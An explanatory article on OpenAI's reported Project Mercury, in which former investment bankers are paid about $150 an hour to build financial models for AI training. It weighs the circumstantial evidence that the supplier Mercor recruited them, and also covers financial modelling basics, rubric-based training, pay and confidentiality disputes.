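# Mercor and OpenAI's Project Mercury: former investment bankers paid to build financial models for AI training

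## Financial models, junior bankers and the market for expert training data before October 2025

Project Mercury is reportedly OpenAI's internal code name for an effort in which former investment bankers build financial models to train its AI. A financial model here is a spreadsheet that computes a company's future accounts, or the result of a deal, from stated assumptions. El Chmouri (2025) disclosed the project in October 2025 in the Bloomberg article *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*. The bankers are expert contractors, professionals who produce or grade AI training material at an hourly rate. OpenAI told Bloomberg that third-party suppliers recruit, manage and pay such people. Mercor, a San Francisco startup, is a supplier of this kind, but El Chmouri does not name it, so any link between Mercor and Project Mercury has to rest on other evidence.

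### Junior bankers on a live deal

Investment banks advise companies that want to buy a business, sell one or raise money. For each deal, junior bankers (analysts and associates in their first years on the job) collect the company's accounts from public filings and from the data room, a store of confidential documents that a seller opens to bidders. They use these to build a financial model in a spreadsheet, estimate the company's value, and prepare slides that a senior colleague can show the client.

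Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) give a fairly detailed breakdown of junior bankers' work in *BankerToolBench*, a test of AI systems on banking tasks. They asked 193 current and former bankers how often juniors do each kind of work and how long it takes. They then had bankers write 100 tasks in roughly those proportions, each based on a job the writer had done at a bank. Thirty-seven of the tasks are financial modeling, 30 are valuation and 27 are client materials such as pitchbooks, the slide decks banks use to try to win business. The average task took bankers five hours, and the longest took 21.

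The gap between five hours and eighty comes partly from volume and partly from revision. El Chmouri says the typical analyst on a live deal works upwards of 80 hours a week and describes a steady stream of requests from superiors to change slides, then change them again, which bankers joke about as "pls fix". When junior analysts at Goldman Sachs complained about their workload in 2021, they asked for an 80-hour limit and fewer last-minute changes to client presentations, Fortune (2021) reported. The slides depend on the financial model, so changing one assumption late in the day can alter figures on many pages, and somebody has to check each of them. Thin staffing makes it worse. Fortune (2024) reported that "staffers", the managers who assign work to trainees, were struggling because banks had come out of a slump in deals with fewer people.

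The checking matters because small mistakes can be expensive. In 2008, a junior associate's mistake with an unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 more assets from Lehman Brothers than it meant to (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*).

In September 2024 JPMorgan capped its junior bankers' week at 80 hours in most cases, with a large exemption for live deals. Fortune (2024) illustrated such a week as six days from about 8:30 a.m. to 10 p.m., with short breaks for meals. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan to Cap Junior Banker Hours, BofA Monitors Workloads* (2024) mentioned complaints across the industry that weeks were rising past 100 hours. Such figures are somewhat unreliable, since one junior banker at JPMorgan and another at UBS admitted in Fortune's article on staffers that they overstated their hours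 in internal tracking systems to protect what free time they had.

### The three-statement model

Much of this work depends on a three-statement model, which forecasts a company's main accounts together. The income statement shows revenue, costs and profit over a period. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a given date, and the cash-flow statement tracks money coming in and going out. According to a William & Mary guide for accounting students, profit from the income statement becomes the first line of the cash-flow statement and also feeds into owners' equity on the balance sheet. Closing cash, the last line of the cash-flow statement, also goes onto the balance sheet, where assets must equal liabilities plus equity.

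Suppose a company buys a machine for 10 and expects it to last five years. Leaving tax aside, the first year's income statement records a fifth of the cost as depreciation, which lowers profit by 2. The cash-flow statement starts from that profit, adds back the 2 because depreciation involves no cash payment, and deducts the 10 paid for the machine. On the balance sheet, cash is down by 10, the machine appears at 8, and equity is down by 2, so both sides fall by 2 and the sheet balances. If the analyst forgets to add back the depreciation, cash is wrong in that year and every later year, because each closing balance is the next opening one. Poeltl and colleagues set one task in which the statements have to agree on each of 3,653 consecutive days, and missing a single $100 expense makes every day after it wrong.

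Interest is awkward to model because the calculation is circular. It depends on how much debt the company carries during the year, which depends on how much cash it had for repayments, which depends on the interest. William & Mary advises charging interest on the opening balance to avoid the circularity. O'Reilly's textbook *Financial Statement Modelling* keeps the circular calculation and solves it with Excel's circular-reference feature. Either method is defensible, and a bank usually has a preference that newcomers have to learn.

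The formulas also have to stay live. Lau and colleagues say that a workbook with results typed in as fixed numbers is unusable in banking, even if the results are accurate, because nothing else updates when a banker changes the purchase price.

### A leveraged buyout in numbers

A leveraged buyout (LBO) is the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company then repays from its earnings. The buyer is normally a private equity firm, which raises money from investors to buy companies and sell them later. Kaplan and Strömberg (2009), in *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity*, put the typical share of debt at 60 to 90 percent of the price. The acquired company, not the private equity firm, is obliged to repay that debt (CEPR 2019).

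For example, a private equity firm might buy a company that earns $10 million a year for 10 times earnings, or $100 million, using $60 million of debt and $40 million of equity, meaning its investors' own money. If earnings grow evenly to $13 million by the fifth year, the company earns about $59 million in total. If interest, tax and new equipment take $34 million of that and the other $25 million goes to the lenders, the debt falls to $35 million. The firm then sells the company for 10 times earnings again, or $130 million. The lenders take their $35 million, leaving equity worth $95 million, about 2.4 times the original investment. The annual return is (95 / 40)^(1/5) − 1, or about 19%.

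Much of this comes from borrowing. If the firm had paid the whole 100 in equity and let the 25 accumulate as cash, it would have finished with 155, a return of about 9% a year (somewhat more in practice, since it would have paid no interest).

Now change one number. If the next buyer will pay only 9 times earnings, the price is 117, the equity is worth 82, and the return drops to about 15%. Bankers lay out such variations in what they call a sensitivity table. This one gives the annual return for two levels of fifth-year earnings and four sale prices, with debt at 35 throughout:

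| Earnings in year five | Sold at 8 times | Sold at 9 times | Sold at 10 times | Sold at 11 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6% | 10% | 13% | 17% |
| 13 | 12% | 15% | 19% | 22% |

The arithmetic is right in every cell, but the returns range from 6% to 22%. Choosing among them requires a judgment about what someone will pay for the company in five years, which no filing contains. The returns in the top row should also be lower, because a company that earned less would have repaid less debt and would still owe more than 35. A properly linked three-statement model would account for this, but this shortcut does not. The five-year holding period is also a guess. In Kaplan and Strömberg's data on buyouts from 1970 to 2007, only 42% had reached a sale or other exit within five years. Receiving the same 95 after seven years would give a return of about 13%.

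So an AI system that had learned only the formulas would be of limited use. The LBO assignments in BankerToolBench start with understanding the company and the deal terms, then cover projections, financing, returns and sensitivities, and end with a finished file for the client. Lau and colleagues left the method and many of the assumptions open because senior bankers give direction without step-by-step instructions.

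### How expert work trains an AI system

In an interview of October 16, 2025, Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described two main ways experts can contribute to AI training. One is to supply finished work for the AI to learn from. A banker writes a request and builds the workbook that answers it, and the developer trains the AI to produce output closer to the banker's. The weakness of this method is that a worked example shows one good answer but not which departures from it would matter. For example, it doesn't show that an LBO model may be fine with its tabs in a different order but is wrong if the debt is in the wrong place.

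The other contribution is a task with a rubric, an expert-written list of specific criteria for scoring an AI's answer. This suits reinforcement learning, in which the AI attempts the same task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the AI more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. Foody, who sells this kind of data, considers it the more valuable of the two. He gives the reasonable argument that one rubric can score many attempts.

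In BankerToolBench each criterion is pass or fail and is weighted 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical). The score is the weight of the criteria passed as a percentage of the total. A toy rubric for the buyout above might require that debt plus equity equals the purchase price (10), that all projected figures are formulas (10), that the return on a sale at 9 times earnings is within half a point of 15.4% (5), and that the assumptions state their units (1). An attempt that got everything else right but typed in its projected figures instead of calculating them would score 16 out of 26, or 62%. Real rubrics average 150 criteria, and Lau and colleagues used an AI grader to apply them. The grader's marks matched the bankers' consensus on 88% of criteria, slightly more often than two bankers agreed with each other.

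Developers can also show an expert two answers and ask which is better. This seems less dependable for spreadsheets. When Lau and colleagues had bankers compare pairs of AI-made files, many later acknowledged forgetting critical checks, such as whether the key figures were formulas.

Lau and colleagues tested whether a banker's rubric can teach an AI by training two small versions of Qwen 3, an openly available language model, on 80 of their tasks, with the rubric score as the only reward. On the 20 tasks used for testing, the smaller version's score rose from 0.01 to 0.13 out of 1, and the larger version's rose from 0.03 to 0.14 with the better of two training methods. Those scores are still very low, and 20 tasks is a small test. But both versions improved even though more than half of the practice attempts earned zero, which gave the training very little to work with.

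Developers cannot get much of this material from the internet. Listed companies publish their past accounts, but the forecast that a bank built for a particular bid normally stays inside the bank. Poeltl and colleagues note that real financial data is often too sensitive to release, and that the makers of an earlier spreadsheet benchmark published only 38 of its 202 tasks, citing intellectual property. Lau and colleagues likewise kept confidential deal information out of their own benchmark. Some of the knowledge may never have been written down. Foody said that in law the right approach often exists only in experts' heads. There is some evidence that this is also true in banking, since AI systems scored significantly higher when Lau and colleagues added the conventions that an experienced banker takes for granted to the prompts.

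That leaves paying people to write it down, which is slow. BankerToolBench took 172 bankers more than 5,700 hours in total, or about 57 hours per finished task.

### Mercor before October 2025

Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, three school friends from the San Francisco Bay Area, founded Mercor in 2023 to match freelance programmers in India with American employers. They automated the screening, including an AI interview in which software asks applicants questions based on their résumés. AI laboratories also needed to find skilled people, to help train their models, and Mercor shifted to supplying expert contractors to laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic. By October 2025 it had just over 300 full-time employees and, by its own count, about 30,000 contractors.

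Foody explains the pay by saying that an expert teaches a skill once and the AI then applies it for billions of users, so even a poet can be worth $150 an hour. As an example of where this leads, he said a banker would teach an AI once how to analyze a data room, instead of analyzing a new one every couple of weeks. Mercor had also turned bankers' work into a test of its own. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes this benchmark, which covers four jobs, including investment banking associate.

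Mercor was recruiting finance professionals for an AI lab well before Bloomberg's report. Simplify's *Finance Expert* (2025), a job-board listing dated June 9, 2025, shows Mercor offering $90 to $150 an hour to people in the United States with at least two years in investment banking or private equity at top firms. Applicants needed financial modeling skills and experience of major transactions such as mergers or stock-market listings. They had to work at least 20 hours a week but could set their own schedule. The listing described the work only as financial research and analysis, and identified the client as a "foundational model AI lab", which fits OpenAI and several of its competitors equally well. At the listing's rates, the hours that went into BankerToolBench would cost between $513,000 and $855,000.

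## What Bloomberg reported in October 2025: the people, the pay and the work

Bloomberg published its article on Project Mercury on October 21, 2025, and Fortune republished the full text the same day. El Chmouri had three sources: documents that Bloomberg saw, one person who asked for anonymity because the information was not public, and an OpenAI spokesperson. The documents mostly concern who took part, and the anonymous person is the only source for the pay and the work itself. The article does not attribute several claims to a particular source, including the figure of more than 100 former bankers.

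| Claim | Source given |
|---|---|
| The code name, Mercury | Documents |
| Former employees of JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Brookfield, Mubadala, Evercore and KKR | Documents |
| More than 100 former investment bankers | None |
| Current MBA candidates at Harvard and MIT | None |
| $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models | Unnamed person |
| The hiring steps | Unnamed person |
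| One model a week, which the contractor corrects after a review | Unnamed person |
| Early access to the AI that OpenAI is building | None |
| Excel workbooks with industry formatting | None |
| Third-party suppliers recruit, manage and pay OpenAI's experts | OpenAI spokesperson |

Some of the claims marked "None" are probably better sourced than they look, since reporters don't repeat an attribution in every sentence. The sentence about early access directly follows the one about pay, so it probably comes from the same person. The mention of MBA candidates directly follows a sentence based on the documents, so it probably comes from them too.

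El Chmouri opens by writing that OpenAI wants to replace junior bankers' grunt work, but gives no source. A day later, Paoli (2025), in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI is coming for Wall Street’s grunt workers*, cited "leaked documents" for a plan to automate entry-level finance tasks. This goes further than Bloomberg's report, in which El Chmouri cites the documents only for the code name and the participants' backgrounds.

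### The people, and who hired them

Three of the seven former employers are not investment banks. KKR is a private equity firm, Brookfield manages investments such as property and infrastructure, and Mubadala invests on behalf of the government of Abu Dhabi. "Ex-investment bankers" is therefore slightly imprecise, unless the people from these three firms had worked at a bank earlier, as many investors have. They would have been useful either way, since an investment firm builds its own models before it commits money and gains or loses money on the result. El Chmouri does not say how many people came from each firm or how senior they were.

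The Bloomberg text does not mention former consultants in the group, but two later articles include them: CNBCTV18's *OpenAI's new project could make junior bankers redundant* (2025) and Dhanam's *OpenAI’s new ‘Project Mercury’ threatens to replace junior bankers*.

In a short statement for the article, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company works with experts to "improve and evaluate the capability of our models across different domains", and that third-party suppliers recruit, manage and pay them. The quoted words don't mention Project Mercury, bankers or $150 an hour, so OpenAI confirmed only the general practice. Baab (2025), in *OpenAI is paying former investment bankers $300,000 a year*, took the statement to mean that OpenAI's goal was "not to replace humans outright", though the spokesperson said nothing about replacing people.

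The statement also makes it doubtful that OpenAI "hired" the bankers, as Baab and others put it. If a supplier recruited them, they would have applied to the supplier. This fits with Shibu (2025), *OpenAI Is Paying Ex-Investment Bankers $150 an Hour to Train Its AI*, which found no public application for the project on OpenAI's careers site.

### Getting in

Applicants dealt with almost no humans, according to the unnamed person. They began with an AI interview of about 20 minutes, then took a test on financial statements, followed by a modeling test.

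The order makes sense as a way to save money. A chatbot can interview any number of people cheaply, and a test on financial statements screens out those who cannot explain, for example, why depreciation lowers profit without using up cash. Applicants do something close to the job only in the last stage. El Chmouri gives no sample questions, pass marks or rejection rates, and does not say how long the two tests took or whether applicants were paid for their time.

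### A week's work

Contractors could choose their hours but were each expected to submit one model a week. They wrote a prompt in simple terms, then built the financial model that answered it. A reviewer commented on the result, and the contractor had to fix any problems before the work went into OpenAI's systems.

The models covered a range of transactions, including initial public offerings and restructurings, the two that El Chmouri names. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and the model helps estimate the value of the company and therefore of each share. A restructuring model is for a company that cannot pay its debts. If the company is worth $70 million and owes $50 million to lenders with the first claim on its assets and $40 million to other lenders, the first group is repaid in full and the second gets half its money back.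 If the company is worth only $60 million, the second group gets a quarter, so the lenders have reason to argue about the valuation.

The contractors worked in Excel and had to follow the industry's formatting conventions, down to margin sizes and italics for percentages. Formatting matters because a junior banker who receives an accurate but badly formatted workbook from an AI still has to spend time fixing it.

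The republished text does not list leveraged buyouts or mergers among the project's tasks. El Chmouri mentions them only when describing what analysts normally do. CNBCTV18, Dhanam and Datamation's *OpenAI Pays Ex-Bankers to Replace Wall Street With AI* nevertheless say the project included leveraged buyouts, and The Decoder's *Bloomberg: OpenAI trains AI to take on junior banking tasks* says it included mergers. They could easily be right, since the two named transactions were only examples and it would be odd to train an AI for banks without the most common kinds of deal. But they cite nothing to support this and may have been guessing.

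Baab attributes three other tasks to Bloomberg: discounted cash-flow analysis, which values a company by its expected future cash, marked down for the wait; writing the financial rationale for deals; and putting together pitchbooks. The republished text doesn't describe any of these as project tasks. (Baab also cites a column by Bloomberg's Matt Levine, so they may come from other Bloomberg coverage.) Cash-flow analysis is plausible, because bankers preparing an IPO often need that kind of valuation. Pitchbooks would be a bigger addition, since a project limited to workbooks would leave out a large part of what junior bankers do. CNBCTV18 and Dhanam also add pitch decks, but the only slides in Bloomberg's account are those that analysts keep revising for their bosses.

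### What OpenAI did with the models

El Chmouri gives little detail about the final step of the weekly cycle, saying only that the corrected work goes into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could use the workbooks as examples for the AI to imitate, or as references for scoring the AI's own attempts. It could also use some of them to test the AI, which would fit the spokesperson's remark about both improving and evaluating models. OpenAI would have to keep those workbooks out of training, because a test is a poor measure of the AI's ability if it has already trained on the answers.

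A plain request followed by a finished workbook looks most like material for an AI to imitate, but this is weak evidence that it was used that way. Mercor's *Investment Banking Expert*, a standing advertisement for bankers interested in AI work, describes projects in which they build a three-statement model and an LBO from company filings, then write the rubric for marking an AI's attempt. The first half of that job would look much like the work Bloomberg's source described. El Chmouri mentions no rubrics, but a contractor who only built workbooks might not know whether someone else later wrote rubrics for them.

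Other outlets tended to fill this gap with detail. The Decoder says the reviewers' feedback goes directly into OpenAI's training data, whereas Bloomberg says the contractor acts on the feedback and the corrected work goes in. A record of the errors and comments would arguably be richer training material than a clean workbook, since it would show what a banker objects to. Datamation says the bankers grade and tune the AI's output, and CNBCTV18 says they give feedback on it. The contractors had early access to the AI, so they may have done something like this, but El Chmouri does not say what the access was for.

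It is also unclear how much material the project produced. If 100 contractors each met the target of one model a week, they would produce 100 models in a week, more than the 80 tasks on which Lau and colleagues trained their small versions of Qwen, and 5,000 in 50 weeks. These figures are upper-end illustrations, because El Chmouri does not say when the project began, how many people were active at once or how many models the reviewers rejected. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026), which announces a product for banks, credits Morgan Stanley and Evercore as design partners but does not mention Project Mercury or contractors' models.

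### Is $150 an hour $300,000 a year?

Baab's headline figure of $300,000 a year is correct only for someone who works about 2,000 hours, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, though the article's text does add "if it were full-time". Bloomberg did not report hours, so every row in the table below is an illustration. The table shows pay at $150 an hour for different weekly hours, assuming 50 weeks a year and one model a week.

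| Hours a week | Pay per model | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $750 | $37,500 |
| 10 | $1,500 | $75,000 |
| 20 | $3,000 | $150,000 |
| 40 | $6,000 | $300,000 |

One model a week sounds like part-time work. The longest task in BankerToolBench took bankers only about half of a 40-hour week, so a contractor who needed the full 40 hours for each model would be very slow or have unusually hard assignments. Reviews and corrections would add some time, and one model may have been a minimum that keen contractors exceeded. Still, a figure between the first and third rows seems more likely than the one in the last row.

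A Mercor listing on Mediabistro gives some idea of the terms for comparable work, though it does not mention Project Mercury. It offered finance professionals $150 an hour for at least 20 hours a week, on a contract that ran to the end of January unless Mercor extended it. Twelve weeks at the 20-hour minimum would pay $36,000. Converting the hourly rate to an annual salary could be misleading, because the work may last only a few months.

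The hourly rate is still high by junior bankers' standards. Entrepreneur's *Wall Street Pay Revealed* reported a survey in which first-year analysts' base pay averaged more than $110,000 in 2024 and most analysts received a bonus of about half their base, for a total of roughly $165,000. That is about $41 an hour over 50 weeks of 80 hours, or $55 if the average week is closer to 60 hours because some weeks have no live deal. A contractor at $150 an hour would match the analyst's annual pay in 1,100 hours, or 22 hours a week.

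The salary OpenAI later offered for a staff position is another reason to be cautious about the $300,000 figure. In mid-2026 it advertised for an investment-banking expert with at least two years of investment experience, at a base salary of $185,000 to $205,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring an investment banker to teach its AI the job*. That is at most about $103 an hour over 2,000 hours. The position also came with equity, which could be worth a great deal, so this compares only cash pay.

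Contractors receive $150 an hour. A supplier would normally charge OpenAI more than that, but Bloomberg did not report the price. If 100 contractors each worked ten hours a week, their pay alone would total $150,000 a week, a small sum for a company valued at $500 billion, even one that had yet to make a profit.

### Who broke the story, and who tested the AI

CNBCTV18 and Dhanam both credit the story to The Wall Street Journal, almost certainly by mistake. Their main facts (the code name, the 100 recruits and the $150) are Bloomberg's, and the copy of El Chmouri's article on Bloomberg Law's site is timestamped 10:06 UTC on October 21, about five and a half hours before CNBCTV18's version.

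Dhanam reports that Morgan Stanley was among the first to test "Mercury's prototypes", and CNBCTV18 says financial institutions were already testing the tools. Bloomberg mentions early access only for the contractors. Morgan Stanley's wealth-management division was using OpenAI's technology at the time, as Dhanam and CNBCTV18 both mention, and they may have confused this with the new project. Morgan Stanley's role as a design partner in 2026 does not show that it was testing anything from Project Mercury a year earlier.

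iAfrica even has a quotation. It cites a source familiar with the project who supposedly told Bloomberg that this was OpenAI's "first major foray into domain-specific automation for high-value industries". The republished text contains no such sentence, and it paraphrases its one anonymous source throughout.

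## What connects Mercor to the project, and what remains unconfirmed

No reliable report appears to name the company that recruited and paid the bankers on Project Mercury. El Chmouri reports only OpenAI's remark about third-party suppliers, and Baab's longer follow-up at the end of October 2025 doesn't identify one either. Neither OpenAI nor Mercor seems to have publicly confirmed that Mercor took part, nor does any contractor. The case for Mercor is circumstantial but reasonably good, although much of the evidence might fit a rival supplier about as well.

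The similar names are weak evidence of a link between Mercor and the project. Mercury was the Roman god of commerce, so the code name would suit a finance project no matter who supplied the bankers.

### Who supplies OpenAI

Mercor sells to OpenAI. The Information reported in July 2026 that Mercor had told potential investors its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer labs such as Thinking Machines Lab. But this doesn't show that Mercor worked on Project Mercury, because OpenAI could have been buying something else, such as coding problems or medical advice.

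OpenAI has also used Mercor's rivals. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* summarizes a Wired report on OpenAI's work with Handshake AI, another supplier of training data. Scale AI, a third supplier, has long served OpenAI, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese article on Mercor's business. OpenAI's spokesperson also mentioned "suppliers" in the plural, but was talking about the company's experts in general. Mercor therefore seems more likely to have supplied some of the bankers than all of them.

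Like OpenAI, Elon Musk's company xAI wanted bankers. It advertised directly for an investment banking expert in mergers and acquisitions, at $45 to $100 an hour. So when Mercor recruits bankers for an unnamed laboratory, the client could be any of several companies.

### The $150 role

Mercor advertised for former bankers at exactly $150 an hour. The work in its listing *Financial Analyst Investment Banking*, which survives as an undated copy on the job board Serendipath, is to build models "akin to those developed at investment banks". Mercor's *Finance Expert, application via RippleMatch* seems to be another version of the same role. Mercor used RippleMatch to recruit applicants, so RippleMatch's copy is probably closer to the original than Serendipath's.

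| | Project Mercury | Mercor's $150 role |
|---|---|---|
| Client | OpenAI | A "leading foundational model AI lab" |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $150 an hour |
| Work | Prompts and Excel models for IPOs, restructurings and other deals | Financial models from scratch, like those the contractor built at work |
| Background | Former staff of banks and investment firms, some MBA candidates | Two years at a top bank or private equity firm; the Serendipath copy adds a deal above $1 billion |
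| Interview | About 20 minutes with a chatbot, on the résumé | About 10 minutes on past deals; the Serendipath copy adds an AI interview on the résumé |
| Tests | Financial statements, then modeling | One technical assessment, under 30 minutes in the RippleMatch copy |
| Commitment | One model a week | At least 20 hours a week in the RippleMatch copy |

Most of the differences are smaller than they look. Mercor routinely leaves the client's name out of its public banking listings, so its absence isn't evidence for or against OpenAI being the client. A junior banker at Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley could easily have worked on a deal above $1 billion, and an MBA candidate with two years at a bank before business school could qualify too. The ten-minute interview may not be a mismatch, because the Serendipath copy gives 20 to 30 minutes for an application that includes the AI interview. Simplify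 also says Mercor normally screens people with a 20-minute AI interview. This would be stronger evidence of a link to the project if Mercor were the only supplier that screened applicants this way, but there is little reason to assume it is.

The tests match less closely, because Bloomberg's source described two of them and half an hour is not long enough to build much of a model. Mercor could have asked applicants to repair a partly built model, or used different tests at different times.

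The dates are also uncertain. The contract runs to the end of February in the RippleMatch copy and to the end of January in the copies on Mediabistro and the job board 4 Day Week, so Mercor probably posted the role in autumn or winter. No copy gives the year. If it was the winter of 2025–26, the work overlapped with Project Mercury or came shortly after Bloomberg's report.

### Mercor's other banking listings

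A lower-paid listing fits the numbers and timing better. In it, Mercor wanted investment banking experts for at least four weeks "beginning in October". The year was probably 2025, because Mercor's site described the listing as a year old in August 2026. A copy on the job board jobRxiv shows "124 hired this month", which is close to the figure of more than 100 bankers in Bloomberg's October 2025 report.

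However, this role paid $100 to $130 an hour, with possible increases for top performers. It also covered pitch decks, memos and industry analysis, and applicants needed experience in only one of the listed areas. Mercor does not say whether all 124 people joined the same project. If they were the bankers Bloomberg reported on, El Chmouri was describing a group that had worked for three weeks at most.

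Mercor has posted so many finance listings that almost any detail in Bloomberg's account is easy to match. Its *General Finance Expert* posting lists Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, KKR and Evercore's research arm among the suggested backgrounds. Those are five of the seven employers El Chmouri names, but any recruiter looking for elite bankers would list them. The pay was $90 to $110, and much of the work was checking AI output.

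Mercor's *Finance Specialist* role most closely matches Project Mercury's tasks. Contractors wrote prompts and produced Excel models, with access to an AI agent that helped them. But they earned $70 an hour, and Mercor wanted 20 workbooks in one week from about ten hours' work. That is half an hour and $35 per workbook, compared with $1,500 for a Project Mercury model that took ten hours.

Each main detail has a counterpart in at least one listing, but no single listing has them all. The next step would be to compare rivals' listings from the same months. If Handshake or Surge AI was also offering bankers $150 an hour in late 2025, the match with Mercor would be much weaker evidence of its involvement.

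### How Mercor recruits and pays bankers

Mercor's listings give a good idea of how a supplier for a project like Mercury works, whether or not Mercor worked on Mercury itself. Mercor keeps a pool of bankers. Applicants upload a résumé and take a short AI interview, which together take about 20 minutes, and Mercor then checks their backgrounds. Nothing more may happen for several months. When a suitable client project begins, Mercor invites people from the pool to a specific listing that gives the rate, the hours and the client.

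A banker with an invitation to Project Mercury could therefore confirm who supplied its bankers. But Mercor tells its contractors not to discuss specifics or suggest on LinkedIn that they worked for its clients, though they may describe the type of work in general terms. Bankers would probably stay silent whether Mercor or a rival with similar rules supplied them.

Mercor also recruits through its contractors' friends. It pays the referrer 20% of what the referred person earns, up to four times that person's hourly rate, so referring a banker on $130 an hour can earn someone up to $520. Mercor's *Meet Matt* profiles a former Bank of America analyst who joined this way during the first year of an MBA at Wharton, after a stint in private equity. Matt's background is similar to those El Chmouri describes, though his business school is different. A supplier that recruits bankers this way can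 fill a project without its client advertising, which might be why Shibu found no application on OpenAI's careers site.

The bankers are independent contractors. They work remotely on their own schedule, and Mercor pays them weekly through Stripe or Wise. Past banking projects have paid $100 to $130 an hour, less than Project Mercury's $150. Mercor can extend a project, shorten it or end it early. Someone working 20 hours a week at $130 an hour would earn $2,600 a week, but that income would stop if the client had enough models.

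Some of Mercor's contractors dispute this status. According to Simplify's summary of a May 2026 Law.com report, a class action alleges that Mercor treated lawyers, doctors, engineers and other experts as independent contractors while controlling their work as an employer would. If the plaintiffs win, this kind of labor could become more expensive for Mercor and possibly for its clients.

### What former bankers may bring with them

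AI laboratories want to know how work is done inside companies, which is hard to learn from outside. Foody told Fortune (2026) that the real opportunity is teaching AI models "what only humans know". In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), which announced Mercor's latest funding round, he writes that the clearest picture of valuable work "lives inside enterprises". A bank has little reason to give a laboratory files that could help automate the bank's business, but its former employees can sell their time.

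One objection is that some of what the former bankers know may belong to the banks they worked for. A former analyst can explain how depreciation moves through the accounts, but clearly can't share a client's private forecasts. Cases such as reusing a bank's own template, or rebuilding a real deal from memory with the names changed, are harder to judge.

Mercor's contract terms exclude confidential and proprietary information belonging to employers, clients or other institutions. That rule is easier to apply to documents than to what people remember. For the $150 role, Mercor wanted models "reflective of what you did on desk" and interviewed applicants about their past deals. A careful person could do both without revealing anything confidential, but would have to decide what counted as confidential while working for a company that wanted realism.

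Lau and colleagues showed with BankerToolBench that this can be done properly. In its standing advertisement, Mercor gives company filings as raw material for a model, and listed companies' filings are also public.

One Mercor contractor alleges that the practice was different. Law in Action describes an April 2026 class action in which Thitipun Srinarmwong says that Mercor's project managers and reviewers encouraged workers to use real data from their firms if they redacted the source or changed it slightly. When Srinarmwong wrote in a way that protected confidential information, reviewers allegedly criticized the work as too short and vague. The allegations don't mention Project Mercury, but they point to a problem with the contract term. A reviewer who keeps asking for more detail could undermine it without asking for a confidential file.

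OpenAI and Handshake asked contractors to upload actual documents, spreadsheets and presentations from past or current jobs, according to Outlook Business's summary of a Wired report. Each file was to come with the original request, such as a manager's instruction. OpenAI provided a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help remove private and proprietary details. This seems like weak protection for a financial model, because someone who knows the industry could often recognize a company from its revenue and the date of the deal. Removing the figures as well would make the file much less useful.

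El Chmouri does not report that anyone on Project Mercury used a former employer's files, and a banker could have built the weekly model from public or invented numbers.

### Mercor's finances in 2026

Mercor depends heavily on AI laboratories for revenue. The Information saw documents showing gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% of the half-year figure, or roughly $559 million, came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

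Meta stopped working with Mercor after a data breach in the spring, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. In April, Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal that workers were suing Mercor for collecting and exposing their personal data.

Mercor still raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Foody wrote that Mercor's network now included more than five million experts, and that the company was selling the same services to large companies as to laboratories. According to 茄子, Mercor expects laboratories to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, though it made this forecast while raising money.

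Mercor's fundraising documents already listed Citi as a customer, 茄子 adds. A bank in that position might want to know what Foody means by writing that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". He may mean only methods for testing AI, but a bank would presumably want its contract to rule out anything more.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of what Project Mercury would have been worth to Mercor. 茄子 reports that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. At that ratio, Mercor would charge $225 for each hour of work by a banker earning $150 an hour. In 2025, when Mercor kept only about 27% of its revenue after direct costs, the charge would have been nearer $205. If 100 bankers each worked ten hours a week, OpenAI's bill at $225 an hour would be $225,000 a week, or $5.9 million over six months. That is just under 1% of Mercor's revenue in the first half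 of 2026, so even someone with access to its accounts might not notice the project in the totals.

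## From October 2025 to December 2026: has AI taken over junior bankers' work?

The day after Bloomberg's article, Paoli published two forecasts, both from people outside banking. Shawn DuBravac, an economist who runs the consulting firm Avrio Institute, expected that within a year firms would try to automate 60% to 70% of the time analysts spent on lower-level tasks, such as formatting spreadsheets, building financial models and assembling pitch decks. He thought headcount could stay mostly flat because senior bankers would find harder work for analysts.

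This forecast is more modest than it sounds. DuBravac predicted only attempts, so a bank that tried and failed would still count in his favor, and the percentage applies only to lower-level tasks. If an analyst spends 50 hours of an 80-hour week on those tasks, the forecast covers 30 to 35 hours, which would still be a very large change.

Ram Srinivasan, a managing director at the real estate services company JLL, expected analysts to become "reviewers and customizers" of AI's work, each supporting more deals at once. He meant this optimistically, but analysts could still lose their jobs. If each analyst can handle five deals instead of four, a bank with the same number of deals needs 20% fewer analysts. It would need 25% more deals to keep them all busy.

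Employers were divided over whether AI would reduce headcount. Paoli cites a McKinsey survey from March 2025 in which 29% of respondents expected generative AI to leave headcount in strategy and corporate finance unchanged over three years, 30% expected an increase and just under a third expected cuts. In a World Economic Forum report from January 2025, 40% of employers expected to reduce their workforce where AI could automate tasks. Neither survey was specifically about investment banks.

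### Routine work as training

Jeanne Branthover, who heads global financial services at the recruiting firm DHR Global, told Bloomberg in March 2025 that missing out on routine work would be "detrimental to the young bankers", Shibu reports. In her view, doing this work by hand teaches them the industry and attention to detail, and gives them confidence with clients.

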